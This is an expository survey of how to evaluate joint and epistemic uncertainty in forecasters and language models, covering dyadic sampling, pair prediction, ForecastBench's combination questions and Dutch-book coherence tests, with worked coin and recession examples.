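Ten random points in a plane are often close enough together for the label of one to be informative about the label of another, but this is rarely true of ten random photographs. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) use a bag of coins to illustrate the problem in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*. Each coin has its own unknown probability of heads, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

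Suppose the bag has 1,000 coins, and two forecasters both give each single flip a 50% chance of heads, which is correct. The first treats all flips as independent and so never learns anything about a coin from its earlier flips. The second makes the opposite mistake and assumes that all coins share one unknown probability. The table shows how far their divergence over ten flips exceeds the lowest achievable value:

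| Ten flips | First forecaster (independence) | Second forecaster (shared probability) |
|---|---|---|
| A random coin each time | 0.003 | 0.52 |
| One coin ten times | 1.08 | 0 |
| Two coins, one picked at random each time | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Ten random draws include the same coin twice only about 4% of the time, so random inputs almost never reveal the first forecaster's error. Flipping a single coin repeatedly reveals that error but not the second forecaster's, whose assumption is harmless when there is only one coin. Flipping two coins repeatedly reveals both errors.

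*Dyadic sampling* draws two inputs at random for each test, then picks one of the two at random for each of the $\tau$ labels. With $\tau=10$, each input usually gets several labels, so the test covers both the dependence between labels at the same input and the dependence between labels at different inputs.

The effect is large even in a model as simple as logistic regression. With five or more input dimensions, a forecaster that assumed independence had less than twice the divergence of the optimal one, even on 10,000 random inputs. Dyadic sampling reached that twofold difference with ten labels and kept working as the number of dimensions grew. On Testbed problems with 100 dimensions, joint scores on random inputs no longer separated the seven methods, but dyadic scores separated them clearly, in much the same order as with two-dimensional inputs.

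Wen and colleagues quote a 2021 study of regression in which Wang, Sun and Grosse concluded that marginal log scores almost entirely determine joint ones in practice. The dimension problem may also explain this apparently contrary result, which one would expect if the test inputs are mostly unrelated.

Osband and colleagues then tested the methods on ten real data sets, including handwritten digits, wine quality and CIFAR-10. After tuning, the methods didn't differ significantly in their marginal forecasts but differed greatly on dyadic scores. These scores had a 0.94 correlation with the Testbed scores.

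The real data sets, however, have only one label per image, so an image that appears five times has the same label each time. The test therefore treats all uncertainty about a label as epistemic, even for a blurred picture that people would label differently. Dyadic sampling can also miss dependence among three or more inputs, as with the two coins and the third value that is 1 exactly when they differ. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a method could score very well on dyadic sampling and very poorly on the full joint distribution. They argue that pairs are enough for most problems, and in particular for Gaussian processes, where means and covariances determine the full joint distribution.

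### Two answers to the same question

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use repeated labels to train a model, not just to test it. They collect two independent answers to each question, for example from two people who label the same image. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. If the model knows the true probabilities, the first answer is no help. If seeing it changes the prediction, the model had something left to learn. (They compare this to a student who only benefits from peeking at someone else's answer when unsure of their own.)

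For an answer $y$ to question $x$, let $\hat p_1(y\mid x)$ be the predicted probability of $y$ as the first answer, and $\hat p_2(y\mid y,x)$ the probability of getting $y$ again after it came first. The epistemic variance is

$$\hat V(y\mid x)=\hat p_1(y\mid x)\,\big(\hat p_2(y\mid y,x)-\hat p_1(y\mid x)\big).$$

For the coin with two heads or two tails, this gives $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$, and for the fair coin $0.5\times(0.5-0.5)=0$.

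A calibrated model can still be far from the true probability for individual inputs, because calibration only requires it to be right on average over the inputs that it can't tell apart. *Second-order calibration* also requires the model to correctly estimate how much the true probabilities vary among those inputs. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model achieves this exactly when it is calibrated at predicting pairs of answers. The estimated variance, $\hat V$, then limits the error in the model's predictions. For example, when $\hat V=0.0005$, the predicted probability is within $\sqrt{0.0005/0.05}=0.1$ of the true one for at least 95% of inputs.

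They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each image, so the share of people who chose each label is known quite accurately. In a harder version they added classes and scrambled the centre of each picture. A method's reported variance should match its actual squared error:

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
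|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design that makes predictions more sensitive to how far an input is from the training data. The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder version, but its reported variance didn't change. Its members all made the same errors, so their agreement wasn't evidence that they were right.

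The method also works when the answers are sentences. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of pi, such as that a digit is even or how to spell it. They measured the model's confidence in a statement by the ratio $\hat p_1(y\mid x)/\hat p_2(y\mid y,x)$, which is the statement's probability as a first answer divided by its probability once the model has seen it as an answer. If the model doesn't know a digit and uses a certain phrasing a fifth of the time, the statement in that phrasing that the digit is seven has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.2. The phrasing cancels out, leaving a confidence of 0.1. For the 2,506th digit, which the model hadn't learned, the confidence was 0.094 for a statement spelling out "seven" and 0.53 for one calling the digit even. For the 236th digit, which it had learned, the confidence was about 1 for statements that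 the digit is eight. Malformed sentences sometimes had values in the thousands, which a calibrated model would never produce, so the researchers suggest rejecting statements with values far above 1 as well as those with low values.

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to numerical outcomes. If a model is calibrated at predicting pairs of measurements of the same input, the covariance it predicts between them equals the variance of the true means among inputs that it can't tell apart. Suppose a model can't distinguish two equally common types of machine part, which last 8 and 12 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years within each type. The total variance is $9+4=13$, and the covariance between two parts of the same type is 4, which is the epistemic share. Most data sets have only one measurement per input. Using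 that measurement twice would make the covariance 13, so the model would learn only the total uncertainty.

### Objections to joint scoring

Johnson and colleagues also question whether joint forecasts over different inputs are the right standard. Many networks don't define such forecasts. Their own network, for example, predicts two answers to the same question but has no joint distribution over answers to different questions. They also argue that a joint score measures how quickly a model could learn from new data, whereas they want to know whether its uncertainty about a given input is correct.

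Their third objection concerns training. Osband and colleagues developed the Epinet in the table, an epistemic neural network, and trained it on single labels. They showed that this leads to good joint forecasts if the data come from a distribution of a known form. Otherwise, the reported uncertainty is not guaranteed to be right, and on CIFAR-10H it was much too low.

The third objection is strong against the Epinet's training but not against joint scores, which can expose a badly trained model. The first two mostly show that the methods serve different purposes. For the medical scans, pair prediction could show that the classifier doesn't know what the grey patch means on any one scan, but not that a single answer would settle all 20. In the bag of coins, the forecaster who assumes a shared probability predicts pairs of flips of any one coin perfectly. Choosing a batch of molecules or deciding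 what to try next requires knowing which inputs share uncertainty, but deciding whether to trust a single answer doesn't.

### Calibration with single labels

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one label per input. It applies to models that give a distribution of probabilities for each input, such as an ensemble in which each member gives one probability. A model is *epistemically calibrated* if, among all inputs that get the same distribution, the label's frequency equals the distribution's mean. Hoarau shows that this is equivalent to requiring that the probabilities' average squared distance from the observed frequency equal their variance.

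On CIFAR-10, reduced to ten yes-or-no tasks, methods with similar predictive performance differed substantially on this test. Dropout and the related DropConnect did well, and random forests did worst. Dropout's good result doesn't conflict with its poor joint score on the Testbed, because the new criterion doesn't test dependence. If $f$ is the observed frequency and $\phi$ a member's probability, then

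$$E[(\phi-f)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(\phi)+(E[\phi]-f)^2,$$

so the condition on the spread holds whenever the mean is right, however wide or narrow the spread. For a fair coin, an ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 passes, and so does one in which half the members predict 0 and the other half 1. The second ensemble gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, an error that shows up only when the same coin is flipped twice.

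## Language models' probabilities for combined events

A user can ask a language model how likely two events are to happen together, even if no data set covers them, but forecasting tests rarely include such questions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that calls for exactly one probability for one event. Even when a chat contains several questions in a row, the model has access only to its earlier forecasts, not the outcomes, so each answer is still a marginal forecast.

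### Five ways to get a joint forecast

Let A be "a US recession begins next year" and B "the US stock market ends next year lower". The answers in this table all describe the same joint forecast:

| Method | Answer | How to score it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for every combination | Both 0.20, only A 0.05, only B 0.15, neither 0.60 | Log or Brier score | The numbers may not sum to 1 |
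| Ask for conditional probabilities | A 0.25; B 0.8 if A happens and 0.2 if not | Log score of A plus log score of B given what happened to A | Some conditions never occur |
| Ask for a correlation | 0.54, with marginals of 0.25 and 0.35 | Compare with the correlation in data | It may not fit the marginals |
| Sample scenarios | 20 of 100 scenarios contain both events | Energy or variogram score, or Brier score of the frequencies | Rare combinations may be missing |
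| Multiply token probabilities | "Yes" to A 0.25, then "yes" to B 0.8 | Joint log score | The result may depend on the order |

Asking for the probability of every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten events have 1,024 combinations. Conditional probabilities are harder to test, since the 0.8 can be checked only if a recession begins. If the 0.25 forecast for a recession is right, three out of four such conditional forecasts can't be tested.

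Some prompts use conditional probabilities only as an aid to thinking. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, includes three prompts written by *superforecasters*, people with an excellent forecasting record. Two of these tell the model to think of related statements and give the odds of the event if each is true. The model then settles on one probability, which is all the benchmark scores. The prompts don't ask how likely the related statements are, so the answers wouldn't give a joint forecast even if the benchmark scored them.

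A correlation is quick to state, but the stated value can be impossible given the two events' individual probabilities. If those are 0.25 and 0.35, the correlation can't exceed 0.79. Each pair of events also resolves only once, so there is no observed correlation to compare with unless one pools many similar pairs.

Sampling scenarios requires no arithmetic from the model, but a combination with a 1% probability will be missing from a set of 100 independent scenarios 37% of the time. Scenarios written in a single reply may not be independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

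### Comparing a joint forecast with its own marginals

One can check whether the stated dependence helps by comparing the forecast with the product of its own marginals. Here the marginals are $0.20+0.05=0.25$ and $0.20+0.15=0.35$, so the chance of both events would be 0.0875 if they were independent.

| What happens | Stated probability | Product of marginals | Log score, stated | Log score, product | Gain |
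|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.20 | 0.0875 | 1.61 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Only the recession | 0.05 | 0.1625 | 3.00 | 1.82 | −1.18 |
| Only the market fall | 0.15 | 0.2625 | 1.90 | 1.34 | −0.56 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.4875 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.21 |

The average gain is 0.15 if the stated probabilities are right, but there is an average loss of 0.16 if the events are independent with the same marginals. The gain varies a lot from case to case, so an evaluator would need about 75 independent pairs like this one for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level.

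Two details matter. The four numbers must sum to 1 before scoring, because the log score uses only the combination that occurred and would otherwise reward a model for giving all four a high probability. The marginals should also come from the same four numbers. If the model separately states a 0.30 chance of recession, using that figure would mix an error in the marginal with the effect of the dependence. (The next section covers such contradictions.)

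### ForecastBench's combination questions

ForecastBench originally asked for this kind of four-way forecast. Each round had 500 questions about single events and 500 *combination questions*, each of which paired two of the single-event questions. The model had to give a probability for each of the four combinations of outcomes. Half of the questions came from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from data sets such as share prices and conflict statistics. The data-set questions asked for forecasts at eight dates, so each combination question based on them needed 32 probabilities. A whole round required about 11,250 probabilities, according to the *ForecastBench* slides by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025).

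The human forecasters answered 200 single questions but no combination questions, because expert time is expensive. Karger and colleagues calculated the humans' combination forecasts by multiplying their probabilities for the single questions. They acknowledge that this puts the humans at a disadvantage, since a person could have taken the dependence between the questions into account.

The next table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The scores for combination questions are calculated from the published averages with and without those questions. The models also received the platforms' crowd forecasts for the market questions.

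| Forecaster | Data sets, single | Data sets, combined | Markets, single | Markets, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.058 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.108 | 0.089 | 0.066 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.176 | 0.160 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| GPT-4o | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.113 | 0.075 |

A combination score should normally be lower than a single score, because three of the four combinations will not happen. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives 0.5 to each single question scores 0.25. If the same forecaster gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations, the score is $(0.75^2+3\times0.25^2)/4=0.1875$. GPT-4o's score of 0.179 on the data-set combinations is barely better than 0.1875.

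The models would probably have done better by multiplying their own marginals. If a forecaster's marginals are calibrated, with an average Brier score of $B$, and the two events are independent, the product has an expected score of $B(1-B)$. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on data-set questions, this is 0.119, well below its actual score of 0.159. For GPT-4o, it is 0.135, compared with an actual score of 0.179. This is a rough guide, since the models weren't perfectly calibrated. But ignoring dependence can't explain why they did so much worse than people, because the human scores didn't account for it either. More likely, the models gave combination probabilities that didn't fit their marginals.

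The questions weren't a very sensitive test of dependence, because the benchmark paired questions from the same source, and two Wikipedia questions might concern topics as unrelated as a vaccine and a chess player's rating. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) first screens pairs by having a language model score them from 0 to 10. Its prompt gives a US election result and economic growth as a sensible pair, and the same result and a weightlifting record as a pointless one. However, the score measures whether anyone might want to know about the combination, and two events can be interesting together but nearly independent.

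ForecastBench scores unresolved market questions against the platform's crowd forecast, but platforms usually publish forecasts only for single questions. Multiplying two crowd forecasts to get a target for the pair treats the questions as independent, so it would penalise a model that correctly stated a dependence between them.

The combination questions have since disappeared. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe rounds of 500 questions in autumn 2025, half from markets and half from data sets, all about single events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* gives the same numbers to people who want to submit forecasts. Neither mentions the change.

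The benchmark therefore now compares models with people only on forecasts of single events. In early 2026, superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.086 against 0.103 for the best models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The institute later announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this because the human forecasts all date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. In any case, parity on single events would be weak evidence of parity on combinations, on which the models of 2024 did particularly badly.

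### Multiplying token probabilities

A language model writes text in small pieces called *tokens* and computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities can give a joint forecast without asking the model to state any probabilities in its answer. *JoLT* (Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for tables of data. The prompt contains some complete rows as text, followed by the known values of a new row, and the model fills in the missing ones. Each value becomes part of the text before the model predicts the next, so multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the joint probability. For a category, JoLT divides the probability of each permitted answer by the total for all of them. For a number, it multiplies the probabilities of the digits and divides by the width of the rounding interval to get a density. It scores the forecasts with the joint log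 score.

In one test of JoLT, a method for getting joint forecasts from language models, Gemma-2 predicted the ratings of 99 films released after the model and which of eight genres each belonged to. Its joint log score was 4.02, compared with 5.59 for TabPFN, a neural network for tables (lower is better). Both had the same average error on the ratings, but Gemma-2 was much better at the genres because it could use the films' titles, which TabPFN can't read. In another test, on silver and gold medals at the 2024 Olympics, Gemma-2 scored 1.87 and TabPFN 5.89. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from dependence. Comparing each model's joint score with the score for the product of its own marginals would show this.

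Shysheya and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the joint distribution depends on the order in which the model predicts the values. In the recession example, a model that predicts the recession first might give it a probability of 0.25 and then give the market fall 0.8 if there is a recession, so the probability of both is 0.20. If it predicts the market first, it might give the fall 0.35 and then the recession 0.4 if the market falls, so the probability of both is 0.14. Each order gives a valid distribution, but at least one of the two must be wrong.

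Averaging the joint probabilities over several orders, which gives 0.17 here, produces another valid distribution. Its log score is never worse than the average log score of the separate orders, because the negative logarithm is convex. The average still depends on which orders one includes, and ten values can be ordered in 3.6 million ways.

The method also requires access to token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their models. Shysheya and colleagues used only open models.

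### Joint distributions given in the prompt

A model can give a poor joint forecast because it doesn't know how the events are related, or because it knows but makes a mistake in the calculation. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) tested the calculation alone by putting the joint distribution in the prompt. In each prompt, they listed how often every combination of several variables' values had occurred, and told the model not to write code.

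One task was to find the most frequent combination. Another was to find the most likely value of one variable given the value of another, which usually means selecting the right rows and adding them up. Accuracy over 100 prompts was:

| Model | Most frequent of 12 combinations | Most frequent of 54 | Conditional question, 12 combinations | Conditional question, 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 21% | 83% | 62% |
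| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 65% | 69% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 80% | 99% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 97% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Pournemat and colleagues conclude that conditional questions are harder, though this isn't true of every result in the table, perhaps because a conditional question has only a few possible answers while the other task has up to 54. The difference was clearer when the models had to state all the probabilities. They reproduced the joint distribution almost perfectly but made larger errors on the conditional one. A worked example in the prompt helped considerably.

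Swapping which label went with which frequency could also change the accuracy, even though the calculation stayed the same. When the prompt listed raw observations that the model had to count first, performance fell by more than 60% as the list grew longer.

These are small or older models, and a current one could avoid calculation errors by running code. But its answer could still be wrong if its estimate of the dependence between a recession and the stock market is wrong.

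### Predicted correlations

In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) gave GPT-4o the names of two variables and a description of the data, then asked it for the correlation between the variables. They tested 2,096 pairs of variables from real data sets, with weak and strong correlations about equally common.

They built a distribution from the token probabilities of the possible answers, then widened it by an amount chosen on 300 other pairs. Its most likely value had the right sign for 78.8% of pairs and was off by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.51 for a forecast that treats every correlation from −1 to 1 as equally likely. The widening mattered a great deal:

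| Source of the distribution | Share of correlations inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, widened | 89.2% |
| Token probabilities, standard smoothing | 59.9% |
| Mean and standard deviation stated by the model | 49.1% |

When the model had to state a standard deviation, it gave 0.1 for 74% of the pairs. Gong and Castro Fernandez think it took the question to be about random variation in a sample of 100 rather than its own uncertainty.

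The test leaves out pairs whose correlation wasn't statistically significant, so it can't show whether the model can tell when two variables are unrelated. A correlation in past data can also differ from the one that remains once a forecaster knows the current conditions. The Schaake shuffle has the same problem.

### Betting on a hidden cause

Benchmarks that score each question separately can reward a forecaster for being overconfident about a shared cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark set in September 2024 with many questions about US politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over the two possible winners of the presidential election. But a forecaster who picks one winner and answers every question as if that result were certain will probably top the ranking if the guess is right.

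They simplify this to a contest to predict coin flips. Someone secretly flips a fair coin first. If it shows heads, each coin in the contest has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Otherwise, each has a 1/3 chance. Before any of the contest coins land, the chance of heads on each is 1/2. A calibrated forecaster predicts 1/2 for every coin, while one gambler predicts 2/3 for every coin and another predicts 1/3.

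Paleka and colleagues score each coin separately. One can add a fourth forecaster, who gives a joint forecast that includes the hidden cause. For a sequence with $h$ heads in $N$ flips, that forecast is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23\right)^{h}\left(\tfrac13\right)^{N-h}+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac13\right)^{h}\left(\tfrac23\right)^{N-h}.$$

The expected log scores for a sequence of 100 flips are:

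| Forecaster | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler who says 2/3 | 63.7 | 86.8 | 75.2 |
| Gambler who says 1/3 | 86.8 | 63.7 | 75.2 |
| Calibrated, assumes independence | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| States the shared cause | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

The gambler who says 2/3 beats the calibrated forecaster whenever at least 59 of the 100 flips are heads, which happens in 48% of contests. If both gamblers take part, one of them beats the calibrated forecaster about 96% of the time. The log score is still proper, since each gambler scores worse on average than the calibrated forecaster, but a contest with one winner rewards finishing first rather than having a good average score.

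The forecaster who states the shared cause also gives each coin a probability of 1/2, so scoring the coins one by one can't distinguish this forecast from the calibrated one. The joint log score favours the shared-cause forecast by 5.0 on average and in about 93% of contests.

A gambler can still win a single contest. A correct guess puts the gambler ahead of the joint forecaster by at most $\log 2=0.69$, however many coins there are, while a wrong guess puts the gambler about 22 behind. Over repeated contests, the joint forecaster soon takes the lead.

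Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models gamble in this way, because their answers are often inconsistent with each other. A model could also benefit by accident. If many models lean towards different election results, the one that happens to lean the right way will look better than it is.

### How many independent questions a benchmark has

Correlated questions contain less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the results on $N$ questions have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, their average is as uncertain as the average of

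$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent results. This number, the *effective sample size*, can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many questions one adds.

In the coin example, the hidden cause gives the chance of heads a variance of 1/36. Each flip has a total variance of 1/4, so the correlation between two flips is 1/9. The difference between a gambler's score and the calibrated forecaster's score has the same correlation between flips. So 100 flips provide as much evidence about that difference as 8.3 independent ones, and a million would provide as much as just under nine.

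Much weaker correlations also matter in a large benchmark. With 500 questions, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective number of questions to 83, and one of 0.05 reduces it to 19. When comparing two models, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores on each question. If both models make the same forecast about an election, most of its effect on the comparison cancels out.

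The number of scored forecasts can overstate the amount of evidence even more. On ForecastBench, the 200 questions for human forecasters produced 498 scored forecasts because the data-set questions asked about several dates. The comparison on data-set combinations used 1,332 forecasts, but the four combinations of a pair are settled together, so the forecasts cover at most 333 outcomes. Many of those pairs also share a question or differ only in the date.

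Writing more questions about the same period doesn't remove the shared causes. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods and changing both the forecast date and the settlement dates for each. If the forecast date stayed the same, one election whose result was unknown on that date could affect every period. When the periods are separated this way, an evaluator can treat each one as a single observation when estimating how uncertain the average score is.

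Dependence between questions can also make a forecaster look perfectly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, and a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% will be perfectly calibrated whoever wins, because exactly one of the 100 is elected. Another forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and everyone else about 0.5%. If a favourite wins, one of the five 10% forecasts comes true, a rate of 20%, and none of the others do, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated despite knowing more. Scoring the election as a single event with 100 possible outcomes corrects this. The second forecaster then gets a log score of about 2.3, compared with 4.6 for the first, where lower is better.

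## Testing language models' probabilities for contradictions

In the recession example, the language model's probabilities for the combinations imply a 0.25 chance of a recession. If the model gives a recession a 0.30 chance in another chat, at least one of its answers must be wrong, and we can tell this before knowing what the economy does. Tests of this kind check whether a set of stated probabilities is *coherent*, meaning that at least one probability distribution fits all of them.

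### De Finetti's theorem

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti linked coherence to betting in 1937. In his setup, each stated probability $p$ is the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell any such bet. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*. De Finetti's theorem is that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against them.

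*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from forecasts of stock returns. Let $z$ be a stock's next-day return divided by the recent standard deviation of its returns.

| Event | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ is from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy 1/3 |
| $z$ is from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy 1/3 |
| $z$ is from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell 1/3 |

The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so its probability should be 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.2611 for the first two bets and receives 0.2722 for selling the third. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the first two bets pays 1/3, which covers the 1/3 that the bettor owes on the third. Otherwise no bet pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps 0.0111.

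One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the stated probabilities fit some distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no set of bets can make money in every case.

We can write each possible outcome as a list of ones and zeros that shows which events happen. In the example, the possible lists are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists. These averages form a flat-sided region, which is a triangle in this example. If a forecast lies outside the region, a flat surface can separate it from the region, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

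To measure incoherence, Andrews and Sarkar use the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake:

$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

Here $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$ (negative if the bettor sells), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly unless there are very many possible outcomes.

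The guaranteed profit is also the smallest $\ell$ for which changing each probability by at most $\ell$ can make the forecast coherent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent up to rounding.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day. They gave language models each stock's last 60 daily returns and split the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. The ranges and their combinations give 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The models estimated each event's probability in a separate session. The whole study used 15 models and 365,100 queries.

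A language model's probabilities should be consistent even across separate sessions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that separate prompts still produce estimates of quantities in one shared probability space. A bettor could also exploit contradictions by placing bets in as many sessions as necessary.

| | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit | 0.0021 | 0.1994 |
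| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.216 |

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B and the least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.1994 means that, on average, at least one of the 14 probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. Rounding to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, which is far less than even the best model's profit.

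Coherence varied about a hundredfold, while the Brier scores stayed close together, partly because daily returns are hard to predict. If returns were normally distributed, a forecaster who knew only their distribution would still score about 0.205 on these 14 events. Coherence therefore separated the models much more clearly, with 101 of the 105 pairs of models differing significantly in guaranteed profit but only 32 in Brier score. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

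Andrews and Sarkar then used GPT-OSS-120B to test questions that link outcomes. They showed it both stocks' returns and asked for the 14 probabilities for each stock and the probabilities of the 16 combinations of ranges. Without the combinations, the guaranteed profit for both stocks together was necessarily the larger of the two separate profits, because any two marginals fit some joint distribution. Adding the combinations raised the profit by 0.0024 on average. Adding questions that linked several days also raised it.

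Adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, so part of this rise could come from the larger number of questions. To rule that out, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events, each with four marginal events and four joint ones. In the linked sets, the joint events completed the breakdown of a marginal event, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In the other sets, the joint events were spread across different marginal events. The guaranteed profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

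When GPT-OSS-120B gave all 14 probabilities in one reply, its incoherence almost disappeared. Averaging five replies to each question helped only a little, since 95% of the answers were the same every time. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt often made the answers less coherent, including one that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

### Ten checks on forecasting questions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* applies ten checks to questions about world events. The researchers built sets of logically related questions using 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 they generated from news articles. They tested eight language models, most of them both with and without written reasoning.

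The next table shows, for each check, the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column gives the share of platform question sets on which OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check.

| Check | Condition | Correlation, platforms | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
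| Negation | $P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | $P(A)\le P(B)$ if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| And-or | $P(A)+P(B)=P(A\text{ or }B)+P(A\text{ and }B)$ | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| And | $P(A\text{ and }B)$ within the Fréchet limits | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Or | $P(A\text{ or }B)$ within its limits | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
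| But | $P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Double conditional | $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A\text{ and }B)=P(A,B\text{ and }C)$ | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Expected evidence | $P(A)=P(A\mid B)P(B)+P(A\mid\text{not }B)P(\text{not }B)$ | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |

The violation is again a guaranteed profit, but the bettor trades with a market maker whose prices move with each trade according to the log score. For the negation, paraphrase and conditional checks, it has a simple form. If $c$ is one stated probability and $x$ is the value that the other answers imply for it, the profit is

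$$-2\log\Big(\sqrt{cx}+\sqrt{(1-c)(1-x)}\Big).$$

A forecast fails if this profit is at least 0.01, which is about the profit when a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. In the recession example, the implied chance that both events happen is $0.25\times0.8=0.20$. A forecast of 0.14 for that chance passes, with a profit of 0.006, but a forecast of 0.10 fails, with a profit of 0.020.

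The conditional and double conditional checks had the most consistently high correlations with accuracy, possibly because some of the other checks are easy to pass. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten, including expected evidence, and fails only the "but" check and the two conditional checks. Those three had the highest correlations on the news questions.

The 0.92 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a small group of forecasters and is the highest of 40 correlations, which include those for a second measure of violation. Better models also tend to do better on tests in general. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

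### Current models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a rule that generalises the expected-evidence check:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

A prompt might contain an inspection log from which the model has to infer which of three faults a machine has. In separate sessions, the model gives the probability of a symptom $X$, the probability of each fault $z$, and the probability of $X$ given each fault. The probability of $X$ can also be calculated from the last two sets of answers, and it should match the direct answer. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The gap was larger for the other five models, especially when the prompt described the evidence in words such as "usually" and $X$ required several claims to be true.

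Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce them, while Gemini's tended to persist.

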